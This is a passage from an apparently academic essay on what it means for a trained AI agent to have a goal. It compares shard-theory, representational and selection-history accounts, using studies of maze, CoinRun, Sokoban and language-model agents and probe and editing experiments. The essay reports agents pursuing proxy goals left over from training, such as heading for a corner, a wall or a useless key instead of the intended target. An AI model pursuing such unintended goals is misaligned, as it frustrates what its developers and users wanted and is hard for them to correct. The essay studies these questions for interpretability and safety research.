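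A fourth feature in the forum post was the distance from the decision square to the corner. Turner and colleagues expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when this distance was large, because that situation is less like training. The regression gave the opposite result. They said this confused them, and further checks suggested that it was a statistical artefact. Another commenter had meanwhile pointed out that the result made sense if the mouse avoids long walks, since a distant corner makes the cheese more attractive by comparison. The theory includes effects of both similarity to training and distance, so unless it specifies their relative strength, it is compatible with either result.

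One critic predicted that the mixture would largely disappear with a stronger learning method. The critic expected a system that learns a model of its environment, given the same training mazes, to reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of the test mazes. One of the researchers replied that he would be somewhat surprised by a figure that high. He also pointed out that even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 region sometimes headed for the top right.

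A result well above 90 per cent would suggest that competing shards are a feature of limited training rather than of learned goals in general. But some defenders of shard theory could accept that result too, because they expect shards to interfere with one another less as a system becomes more coherent. The system's behaviour would then look like the pursuit of a single goal, so they would need evidence from inside the network that it still had more than one shard.

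## The representational view: a goal is an internal state with its own role

Shard theorists find evidence from inside a network helpful where behaviour leaves the matter open, but representationalists treat it as the main evidence that a system has goals at all. A representation is an internal state that stands for something, as a mark on a map stands for a town. Representationalists hold that a system believes or desires something only if it contains a representation of that thing with the right causal powers. A desire, for example, has to motivate the system to bring about what it represents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most of his contemporaries in the philosophy of mind probably accept some version of this view about belief.

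On this view, an agent has the goal of reaching the wall only if it has an internal state that represents being at the wall and causes it to choose actions because they lead there. That state must also be distinct from the states that represent where the wall is. It isn't enough that the agent reliably ends up at the wall, or even that it would change course to get there.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite three conditions that Jerry Fodor placed on beliefs and desires. They must have content that the world can match or fail to match, they must cause things, and the generalisations of common-sense psychology must be largely true of them. For example, someone who wants coffee and thinks there is some in the kitchen will tend to go there. The text stored by the party-planning agent in the simulated town easily meets these conditions, and anyone can find the agent's goal by opening a file. A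 trained network has no such file, so researchers have to work out which of its activations represent anything and what role they play.

### Telling a belief from a goal

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to know a system's attitudes as well as its concepts. An AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though both represent a war. Similarly, finding that a network represents the wall doesn't establish whether reaching the wall is its goal.

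Chalmers describes two kinds of principle for deciding what an internal state represents. Information principles are based on what the state correlates with, and use principles are based on the processing and behaviour it drives. Researchers rely on information when they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the world from a network's activations. They rely on use when they change the activations and see what the network does differently.

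The information a network encodes is, on its own, a poor guide to its goals. A network's belief about the wall's position changes when the wall moves, so a probe can learn to read it. But a network that always seeks the wall has the same goal on every level, which gives a probe no variation to learn from. Chalmers also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A network with only one goal might encode it only in its weights. So researchers who look for goals in activations are likely to find beliefs instead.

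### Editing the belief and editing the goal

The representational view makes a prediction about what happens when someone changes these states from outside. Suppose a network chooses its action a from a belief state b and a goal state g:

a = plan(b, g).

If an experimenter replaces the belief b with b′, the agent should take whatever route would lead to its old goal if b′ were true. If the experimenter replaces the goal g with g′, the agent should use the same planning ability and the same beliefs to reach a new outcome.

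For example, suppose an agent's goal is a coin to its left, and there is a gem to its right. If an experimenter makes the agent believe the coin is on the right, it should go right. If the experimenter instead makes the gem its goal, it should also go right. The two edits lead to different behavior only when something else changes. After the goal edit, the agent should change its route if the gem moves, but not if the coin moves. After the belief edit, it should still ignore the gem.

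An experimenter who could edit an agent's beliefs directly would avoid the difficulty with frozen policies, because the agent would not need to learn anything. If both agents were given the belief that coins are at the left end of the level, the coin-seeker should turn round and the wall-seeker should carry on. The difference between them would be real, even though no record of their ordinary behaviour could show it.

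The test works only if the network has separate internal states for the belief and the goal. Training didn't require this of the CoinRun agent, because neither its target nor where to find it ever varied, so a single circuit could have served as both. The dispute over channel 55 in the maze network was hard to resolve for a similar reason.

Researchers have had some success editing beliefs. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues located the part of the language model GPT-J that was most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it to produce "Rome". The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. As predicted for a change in belief, the recommended route changed while the model still tried to get the visitor to the tower. However, the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about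 a tower in Rome, so the new belief was not well connected to the rest of what it represented. In another experiment, researchers edited the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello so that they represented a white tile on a square instead of a black one, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile. Chalmers notes that the method used on GPT-J does not yet apply to goals, though he thinks it might be possible to extend it.

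### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Ngo and colleagues left open how far networks trained without an explicit model of their environment can plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) presents strong evidence that one such network plans. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network has a memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

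Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for each. They trained linear probes to predict these from the network's 32 activations for each square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions for a whole board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

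The paths also developed over time, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some examples the network replaced an unworkable short path with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate, which suggests that the network used the time to improve its plan.

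To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They made 25 levels of each of two types and turned them into 200 by rotation and reflection. In one type, the player could walk to the boxes by either route. In the other, it could push a box to a target by either route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The figures in brackets are for random vectors of similar size.

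| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The box's route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors' success varied greatly between sets, so the contrast for boxes is much less convincing in the first layer than in the third. Overall, though, the network clearly uses the information the probes decode.

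Bush and colleagues edited a plan, which is neither a belief about the present state of the board nor a goal. Their results resemble the prediction for a belief edit, because the route changed but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Something in the network therefore kept the outcome fixed, but the main experiments did not identify it or redirect it to another outcome.

It is hard to say what would count as editing the network's goal. Making it treat an empty square as a target might well lead it to push a box there, but this would probably give it a false belief about where the targets are, while its goal would still be to put boxes on targets. Changing the goal would require making the network use the same search to do something else with the boxes, such as lining them up along a wall. The network has only ever needed one goal, and its plans start from boxes and targets, so the goal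 may be built into how the search works, in which case there would be no separate state to edit.

### A language model in a grid

A language model is a more promising place to look, because it receives its task in words and the task can change between prompts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through mazes drawn in text, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole maze, with the goal square marked G, and included an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

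The researchers trained a small neural network as a probe to predict what was on each square of the maze from the model's activations. It was right about 70 per cent of the time overall and 75.7 per cent of the time for 11-by-11 mazes, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. It labelled the goal square correctly 83 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on maze size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. Walls were less clear. The model therefore appears to have a coarse map that shows its own position and the goal most clearly.

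Arghal and colleagues used the map to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one, which suggests that false beliefs explain many of them. But with only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Between 61.1 and 86.6 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the decoded maze were right in the real one, depending on the maze's size. The model evidently had better information than the probe could extract, so a mismatch between the decoded map and the real maze is not always a false belief.

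They also tried to read up to ten future moves from the activations at once. A decoder predicted the model's next move 66.49 per cent of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time before. Activations from before the reasoning were more useful for predicting longer sequences, but the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing among four directions would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time, though a guesser who knew that real routes often repeat the same move would do better. The evidence for a plan of several moves is therefore weaker than in Sokoban, where researchers changed the plan and the behaviour changed accordingly.

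Arghal and colleagues also intervened on the model by copying activations into the original run from a maze in which the player or the goal square was somewhere else. Replacing activations in one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens for the maze or just before the answer. In 144 control runs where the best move was the same in both mazes, the model's move stayed the same. The information that guides the move thus seems to be spread over many layers.

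The study decoded the model's representation of where the goal square was, which is a belief in the relevant sense. A model that wanted to avoid the square would also need to represent its location. The probe gives no evidence of a state that makes the model seek the square, and moving the square in the copied activations changes only the model's belief about the maze. A goal edit would copy activations from a run with the same maze but a different instruction, such as to reach the top-left corner. If the model then reached that corner from many starting points, around walls it had not met in the other run, that would be good evidence of a state that specifies the outcome.

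One behavioural result suggests that something besides the instruction may influence what the model seeks. In mazes with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and only one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the instruction.

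The key might then be a proxy goal left over from training, much as in Keys and Chests. But the prompt explained at length that the agent needs a key to open a door, so the model might have picked up the key because it wrongly expected to need it. The map probes could not help distinguish these explanations because their categories did not include keys. Doing so would require checking whether the model represented a door that wasn't there.

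### Training a classifier to recognise goals

One could train a classifier to recognise networks that have goals, instead of looking for a particular goal state. Xu and Rivera took a step in this direction. In their artificial environments, which had ten states and four actions, the classifier used only features of each policy's behaviour, and the most informative feature was how often the policy stayed where it was. They looked inside a network only in their experiment with LLaMA-2-7B.

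That classifier distinguished copies of the model fine-tuned on a few words of each text from copies fine-tuned on all of them. It also worked on copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It placed copies trained on ten tokens (words or parts of words) per text between those trained on one token and those trained on all. Xu and Rivera chose this contrast as an analogy with rewarding a policy in few or many states. A policy rewarded in only a few states has to look far ahead to obtain reward, so they expect sparse reward to produce more goal-directed policies.

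The classifier's success on new problems shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but the labels recorded only how many tokens each copy had learned from. Predicting one token of a mathematics text requires no more foresight than predicting all of them. If the analogy fails, even a perfect classifier would detect only sparse training. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems really are goal-directed.

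Better labels would not remove the difficulty, since whoever trains the classifier must already have decided which networks have which goals. If the labels came from the rewards used in training, the classifier would learn to assign the CoinRun agent the goal of getting the coin. If they came from behaviour on altered levels, it would learn to assign the goal of going right, both to the agent and to a rule-follower. Either way, the classifier could at best reproduce the classifications of another account of goals. An intervention doesn't depend on labels in this way, because it tests what a state does.

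### What a goal state must be able to combine with

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes two properties that underlie most formal accounts of goals, but does not present them as necessary and sufficient conditions. Goals control behaviour rationally, directing the agent towards actions that make the outcome more likely. Goals are also compositional: they combine systematically with other representations. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch. Habits don't combine with new knowledge like this. Psychologists use this difference to test rats. If the water in a maze is no longer in its old place, a rat that keeps going there is acting from habit rather than on a goal.

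Goals also combine with one another, and Abel and Ho use an example to show that this differs from combining behaviours. A rat may want a big cheese and a small blue one, or the big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before working out the best route gets it all three. This suggests a way to test the shard view. If each influence pushed a mouse towards its own target and the pushes added up, the mouse would take the averaged route. A network that took the longer route to all three cheeses would have to combine the targets before it planned.

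Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics to separate a goal's form from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form might be a reward for each experience, and the meaning is the resulting preference among policies. Two forms can have the same meaning. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policies are better. Similarly, the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more mean nearly the same thing.

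On this account of meaning, looking inside an agent may not reveal whether its goal concerns the coin or the wall. In CoinRun's training levels, a reward for reaching the wall and a reward for getting the coin rank policies almost identically, so they hardly differ in meaning there. To distinguish them, a representationalist needs either a wider range of environments or a finer account of content, perhaps one that draws on what the state came to carry information about. The edit test helps because it shows which beliefs the goal state combines with.

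A goal state may also have a form that researchers aren't looking for. Abel and Ho report a theorem that some sets of acceptable policies do not correspond to any reward that depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose an agent comes to two junctions in succession, reaching the second whichever way it turns at the first, and its goal is to turn the same way at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ those at the second. The acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. A search for a map of how desirable each place is would therefore miss this goal, even in a network that had it.

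### Competence without a separable goal state

Critics can object that, on this view, some systems that plainly seem to have goals lack them. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, may contain no state that represents winning and could be changed to make it play for something else. Yet it beats people who are trying to win. A thermostat, by contrast, passes the edit test easily. Turning the dial makes the same mechanism produce a new temperature, and holding a candle near the sensor makes it behave wrongly while its aim stays the same. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has goals in a broad sense, but it would be strange if a thermostat had a goal and AlphaGo's policy network did not.

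In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained networks with memory, but no explicit model of the world, to survive in a 96-by-96 arena with food, water and predators. The agents explored each new arena and later returned directly to places where they had found food. The researchers used a regression on the agents' choices to infer what they looked for in a food patch. It showed, for instance, that the agents preferred patches where they had eaten less often. These preferences are real regularities, but they need not correspond to any single internal state.

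A representationalist can reply that a goal state need not be in one place. When researchers changed the language model's map one layer at a time, its behaviour stayed the same, but changing the map in every layer did affect behaviour. Failure to find a goal in one channel or layer is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The state might also be in the weights. But if any pattern of weights that reliably produces an outcome counts as a representation of that outcome, every competent system has a goal state, and the representational view becomes the same as the dispositional one.

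It would be more consistent to accept that some competent systems have no goals, as we already do for the rat that runs efficiently to where the water used to be. We can also test whether a network has a separate goal state. If it does, a small change to that state should redirect all its skill to a new outcome, whereas a network without one should have to relearn much of what it does. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained to collect the coin falls somewhere between. It needed little further training, so its skill with obstacles evidently survived the change of target, which suggests that the skill was at least partly separate from the earlier target. But retraining can alter weights anywhere in the network, so this result doesn't show whether a single state specified the target.

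The reply may not satisfy someone concerned about safety, since a network that reliably does harm is dangerous whether or not it represents the harm as an outcome. The difference matters more for correcting the network. An engineer might correct a network with a separable goal by changing one state, and could check the result by giving the network new beliefs. Without such a state, the engineer would have to change the behaviour situation by situation or retrain the network.

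## The selection-history view: a goal is what the behaviour was selected for

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of it, and mostly gets fed this way. When such a thing appears, certain cells in the frog's visual system become active and trigger the snap. Someone could know every detail of this mechanism and still wonder whether the activity stands for flies, for food or for small dark moving things. A frog that snaps at something inedible has made a mistake if the activity stands for food, but not if it stands for small dark moving things.

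Teleological theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led selection to favour them. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept our ancestors alive, and a heart too damaged to pump still has that function. Many teleological theorists count learning as a kind of selection. If training also counts, a network's goal could be the effect for which training favoured its behaviour, whatever the network does now.

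### What the frog's detector is for

According to Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His example was a sea bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down to oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacterium, it swims up and dies. The magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Since they indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field, their history supports both descriptions. Dretske's first solution was to require learning. A creature that can always learn new ways of detecting food has a state that stands for food, because no fixed list of signs covers everything the state responds to. By this standard, a frog with only one way of detecting food would have a state with no definite content.

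Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, which in the frog is the system for catching prey. In the past, this system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutrients, so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

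Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot decide between such answers. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies, and only flies, were small, dark and moving. Then snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so we can describe the detector's function either way.

### Selection of and selection for

The standard reply comes from Elliott Sober, who illustrates it with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having several levels, with narrower holes towards the bottom. When someone shakes balls of different sizes and colours through it, only the smallest reach the bottom, and these happen to be green. There is selection of green balls but not for them, because size, not colour, determines which balls get through. In general, there is selection of a trait if those that have it do better on average, and selection for a trait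 if having it causes them to do better.

Two traits can therefore always occur together even when there is selection for only one of them. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, notes that Fodor accepts this about the toy, because the way the toy works settles which trait matters, and asks why mechanisms in nature could not settle it too. In a later exchange, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini granted that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find the cause by trying each separately. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that biologists can do the same with hearts, by muffling the thumping noise without stopping the pumping, or the reverse. Such experiments reveal a causal difference that exists even in a population where every heart pumps and thumps.

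The reply works for the thumping noise, which contributed nothing to survival, but the frog is a harder case. Its ancestors got fed by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped them survive. Neander makes the same point with an antelope gene that alters haemoglobin, so that the animal's blood takes up more oxygen and it can live on higher ground, where it finds richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, and nothing in the selection history singles out one of them as the gene's function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing.

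### Selected for reaching coins

In CoinRun, we know exactly how the selecting mechanism worked. The game gave a reward when the character touched the coin. Without the coin there would have been no reward, but removing only the wall would not have changed the reward, so the wall is like the colour of the balls.

Sober calls a trait an adaptation for some effect if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused that effect. Training favoured running right and clearing obstacles because this got the agent to the coin, so by analogy the running is an adaptation for getting coins. Training keeps adjusting one network instead of sorting finished ones, so it is not a filter like the toy. But Luque argues that natural selection need not be a filter either. If every bird on a rich island survives and breeds, and those with a faster metabolism breed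 more, there is still selection for fast metabolism.

On this view, the agent that runs past a coin to the wall would be mistaken about where the coin is. David Papineau's theory of desire and belief explains how the mistake would arise. He holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it, and that a belief is true if the world is such that acting on it satisfies the desire. If a desire for food sends someone to the fridge, the belief that goes with it is that there is food in the fridge. Similarly, if the agent desires coins, whatever makes it run right amounts to a belief that the coin is at the right-hand end.

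However, the antelope's problem also arises here. The history excludes the wall itself, which contributed nothing to the reward. But reaching the end of the level did contribute, because that was how the agent got to the coin, which in turn led to the reward and the resulting change in the weights. One could say that reaching the end was only a means to the coin, but by the same reasoning the coin was only a means to the reward, so the history does not single out the coin.

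Neander's approach gives yet another result. If the agent does not respond to the sight of coins, as the test with invisible coins suggests, training cannot have selected its visual states for responding to them. Although her theory concerns perception rather than goals, it suggests that the agent's states represent pits, monsters and the layout of the level, but not the coin.

Paul Pietroski tells a story that closely resembles the case of the wall. The kimu are colour-blind animals, but a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski thinks they simply want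 to see red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would eagerly go to it, and they might not recognise a snorf even at close range.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But this reading makes it hard to explain why the kimu would run to the flag, except by saying that they cannot detect snorf near red things. Pietroski's description seems to me a more natural reading of ordinary desire. Selection can give an animal a desire because of an effect the animal neither wants nor knows about. By the same reasoning, the presence of coins at the end of the level could have led training to produce an agent that seeks the end of the level.

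### What the training signal could tell apart

The opposing argument starts from the training algorithm's input, a record of observations, actions and rewards that does not include the reason for each reward. Because the coin always lay in the same place, a game that rewarded reaching that place would have produced the same record. Training never treated the coin and the place differently, so on this argument it is indeterminate whether the function of the agent's behaviour is to reach the coin or to reach the place.

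Whether this is right depends on what counts as the selecting mechanism. The learning algorithm alone does not respond to coins as opposed to places, but if the mechanism includes the game, the coin made the difference. The analogy with biology favours including the game, since we count predators and pasture among the causes of selection even though an animal's genes do not record why its ancestors survived.

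The indeterminacy would also be fragile, because a single training maze with the cheese away from the corner would be enough to make cheese the determinate function, even if that maze had almost no effect on the network. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese away from the corner in a tiny share of training mazes, the reward did distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, but the trained mice still headed for the corner.

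Some philosophers accept that content can be indeterminate. Papineau thinks it is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and the CoinRun agent may well lack these. Karl Bergman compares indeterminate content to vagueness and argues that accepting it would not be catastrophic for teleological theories. If the agent's content were indeterminate, there would be no fact about whether it seeks the coin or the place, and the claim that it pursues a proxy goal would be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

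### Butlin on functions and goals

A heart has a function but no goals, so a selection-history view of goals needs a further condition. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, bases one on the difference between two kinds of training. In supervised learning, a network receives an input, produces an output and then receives the correct output. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories this way. Its parts have functions because its weights persisted as a result of producing correct labels. But its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

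Reinforcement learning makes this possible. Butlin's main example is Q-learning, in which a system estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. Suppose a coin is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The step onto the coin comes to have a value of 10, the step before it 9, and a jump before that 8.1, although neither of the earlier moves earned anything itself. The system thus learns to jump because of what jumping leads to.

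Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if two conditions hold:

- it produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning;
- that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some form of feedback over whole episodes.

A frozen policy still qualifies because its outputs result from such a process, but a network trained by supervised learning to copy the policy's every move does not, even though it behaves identically.

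Butlin does not discuss CoinRun, but its agent seems to meet both of his conditions, since estimates of future reward guided its training. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, so the agent's goal would be reward, or perhaps the coin on which reward depended. Reaching the wall could at most be a means to that goal. Even if the agent only follows the rule "move right and jump", it still has this goal, because training favoured the rule for the reward it brought. The classifier that mistook snow for wolves, by contrast, has a function, which it performs badly, but no goal.

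Butlin does not intend his account to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. Someone could therefore accept it and still hold that the CoinRun agent has a proxy goal in one of these other senses.

### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the functions relevant to what an AI system represents come from people's intentions rather than from its training history. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the whole system's function.

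On this proposal, a component can have a function that its designers don't know about. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted the concrete to last, so forming the plates counts as the minerals' function. The main argument for the proposal is that researchers who study a network's internals usually want to know how those internals contribute to the tasks people now use the network for, or why the network fails at them.

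The proposal concerns representation, but if it is extended to goals, an agent's function can change with its user even when its weights stay the same. If people use the CoinRun agent to collect coins, its function is to collect coins, and running past one to reach the wall is a malfunction. If someone else uses the same agent to check that levels can be completed, its function is to reach the wall at the end, and running past the coin is not a malfunction.

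Defining a system's goals by what its builders and users intended works well for deciding when a product is faulty, but poorly for proxy goals. Safety researchers worry that a system may pursue something none of those people intended. Under this definition, that could not happen, and every case of goal misgeneralization would be a malfunction.

### Same weights, different histories

The main objection to historical theories comes from a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks and acts just as Davidson would, but he has no history of selection or learning. Teleological theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs or desires, which many people find incredible.

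A similar case could actually occur with neural networks. Suppose one team trains an agent in the ordinary game, which rewards touching the coin. A second team changes the game to reward reaching the coin's usual place, whether or not a coin is there. Both teams start from the same weights and use the same levels and random numbers. In training the coin is always in its usual place, so both agents get the same reward at every step, every update is the same, and the finished networks are identical.

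If the selecting mechanism includes the game, the first network's goal is to get coins and the second's is to reach a place. On a level where the coin has moved, both networks make the same moves, but only the first makes a mistake. If the teams mixed up the two files, no test of the networks could show which was which.

Defenders of historical theories reply that things can behave identically and still differ in kind. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, even if people thought it was. Similarly, our intuition that Swampman has beliefs may be wrong about what beliefs are. Biology already has kinds that depend on history, such as species and offspring. Butlin accepts the implication that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

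Dretske tries to weaken the intuition with another example. A storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, except that the needle of its fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it has not failed to do anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Another reply is that people on dialysis still have kidneys, which would not count as kidneys if organs were classified only by what they can do.

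These replies make a good case that functions depend on history, but goals may be different. A doctor who knows what a failing kidney is for knows that something has gone wrong, but has to examine the kidney to predict what it will do next. Likewise, the training history explains why the CoinRun agent runs right and why its trainers should regard a missed coin as a failure, but the two teams' networks show that it adds nothing to what the weights already determine about where the agent will run. The comparison with water also assumes that the theory gives the right answers in real cases, which is the point in dispute for agents like this one.

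History does not even predict how the networks respond to further training, because that depends on the rewards they receive from then on. If both networks continued training in the first team's game with the coins moved around, they would change in exactly the same way.

Some theorists hold that only recent selection determines function, which explains why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flying. This view has an odd consequence for networks. Suppose the first team hands its finished agent to the second team, which trains it further for a long time with the coin still in its usual place. The agent already earns nearly all the reward it can, so its weights might hardly change, but on this view its goal would eventually change from the coin to the place.

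## Tests that separate a false belief, a wrong goal and a habit

The two teams in the Swampman-like example ended up with identical networks, so no experiment could tell them apart. Experiments are usually more useful in disputes about proxy goals. A coin-seeker with a false belief, a wall-seeker and an agent that runs right from habit may all make the same run, but they should react differently to some kinds of new experience. Psychologists have the same problem with animals, which cannot report what they want, and have developed tests for it. They define a habit as a response that a situation triggers because it was rewarded in the past, regardless of what it leads to now. This matches the rule-following account of the CoinRun agent.

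### Different beliefs, same run

Suppose a coin lies either beside the wall or on a ledge halfway along the level, and an agent has time to reach only one of these places. One agent values only the coin, at 1, and believes there is a 0.9 chance that it is beside the wall. For this agent, running to the wall has an expected value of 0.9 and going to the ledge has an expected value of 0.1. A second agent knows that the coin is on the ledge but values being at the wall at 1 and the coin at only 0.1, so both agents run to the wall.

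Making the run riskier hardly helps. If the agent has to clear a pit on the way to the wall and succeeds with probability p, the coin-seeker should still choose the wall when 0.9p > 0.1, that is, when p is above about 0.111. The wall-seeker should choose it when p is above 0.1. Their choices would therefore differ only if the agent cleared the pit between 10 and 11.1 per cent of the time. If the wall-seeker valued the wall at 0.9 instead of 1, their choices would never differ.

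The reason is that beliefs and values affect a choice only through their product. If P(s) is the probability that the agent gives to a state s, and U(a, s) is the value of action a in that state, the expected value of the action is

Σ P(s) · U(a, s).

Now replace P with other beliefs P′ that also give every possible state some chance, and replace U with

U′(a, s) = U(a, s) · P(s) / P′(s).

The expected value of every action stays the same. For example, an agent might think the coin equally likely to be in either place, but value a coin beside the wall at 1.8 and a coin on the ledge at 0.2. It would also rate going to the wall at 0.9 and going to the ledge at 0.1.

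Telling the agents that the coin is on the ledge would separate the coin-seeker from the wall-seeker, because only the coin-seeker would go there. The agent that prefers coins beside walls would also go to the ledge, so this test would not separate it from the coin-seeker. If both agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, they will continue to rank actions the same way as each other after any evidence, because the evidence multiplies both sets of probabilities by the same factors. We can rule out the agent that prefers coins beside walls only by assuming that a coin is worth the same wherever it lies.

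### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything that comes between wanting and doing, including skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy π completely can conclude only that

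p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. In CoinRun, such a planner would make the agent run right whether it wanted coins, walls or lava. This is a fair description of a habit, since a habit does not depend on what the agent currently wants.

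This problem is more serious than the ambiguity that Koch and colleagues noted in inverse reinforcement learning. An observer who is sure that an agent acts optimally can tell two reward functions apart by watching the agent in more environments. Watching the person in more environments would not help here, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then consider three pairs that fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person:

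- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward.

If a planner p and a reward function R together produce π, a short program can apply p to R, so K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. Each of the three odd pairs can also be built from π by a short program, so each is at most a small constant more complex than π. No sensible pair can therefore be much simpler than the odd ones. For a similar reason, simplicity cannot even settle whether a reward is good or bad. If p and R produce π, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before applying p. An agent that hates coins and reliably does what it should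 least want to do is therefore about as simple as one that likes coins and pursues them well.

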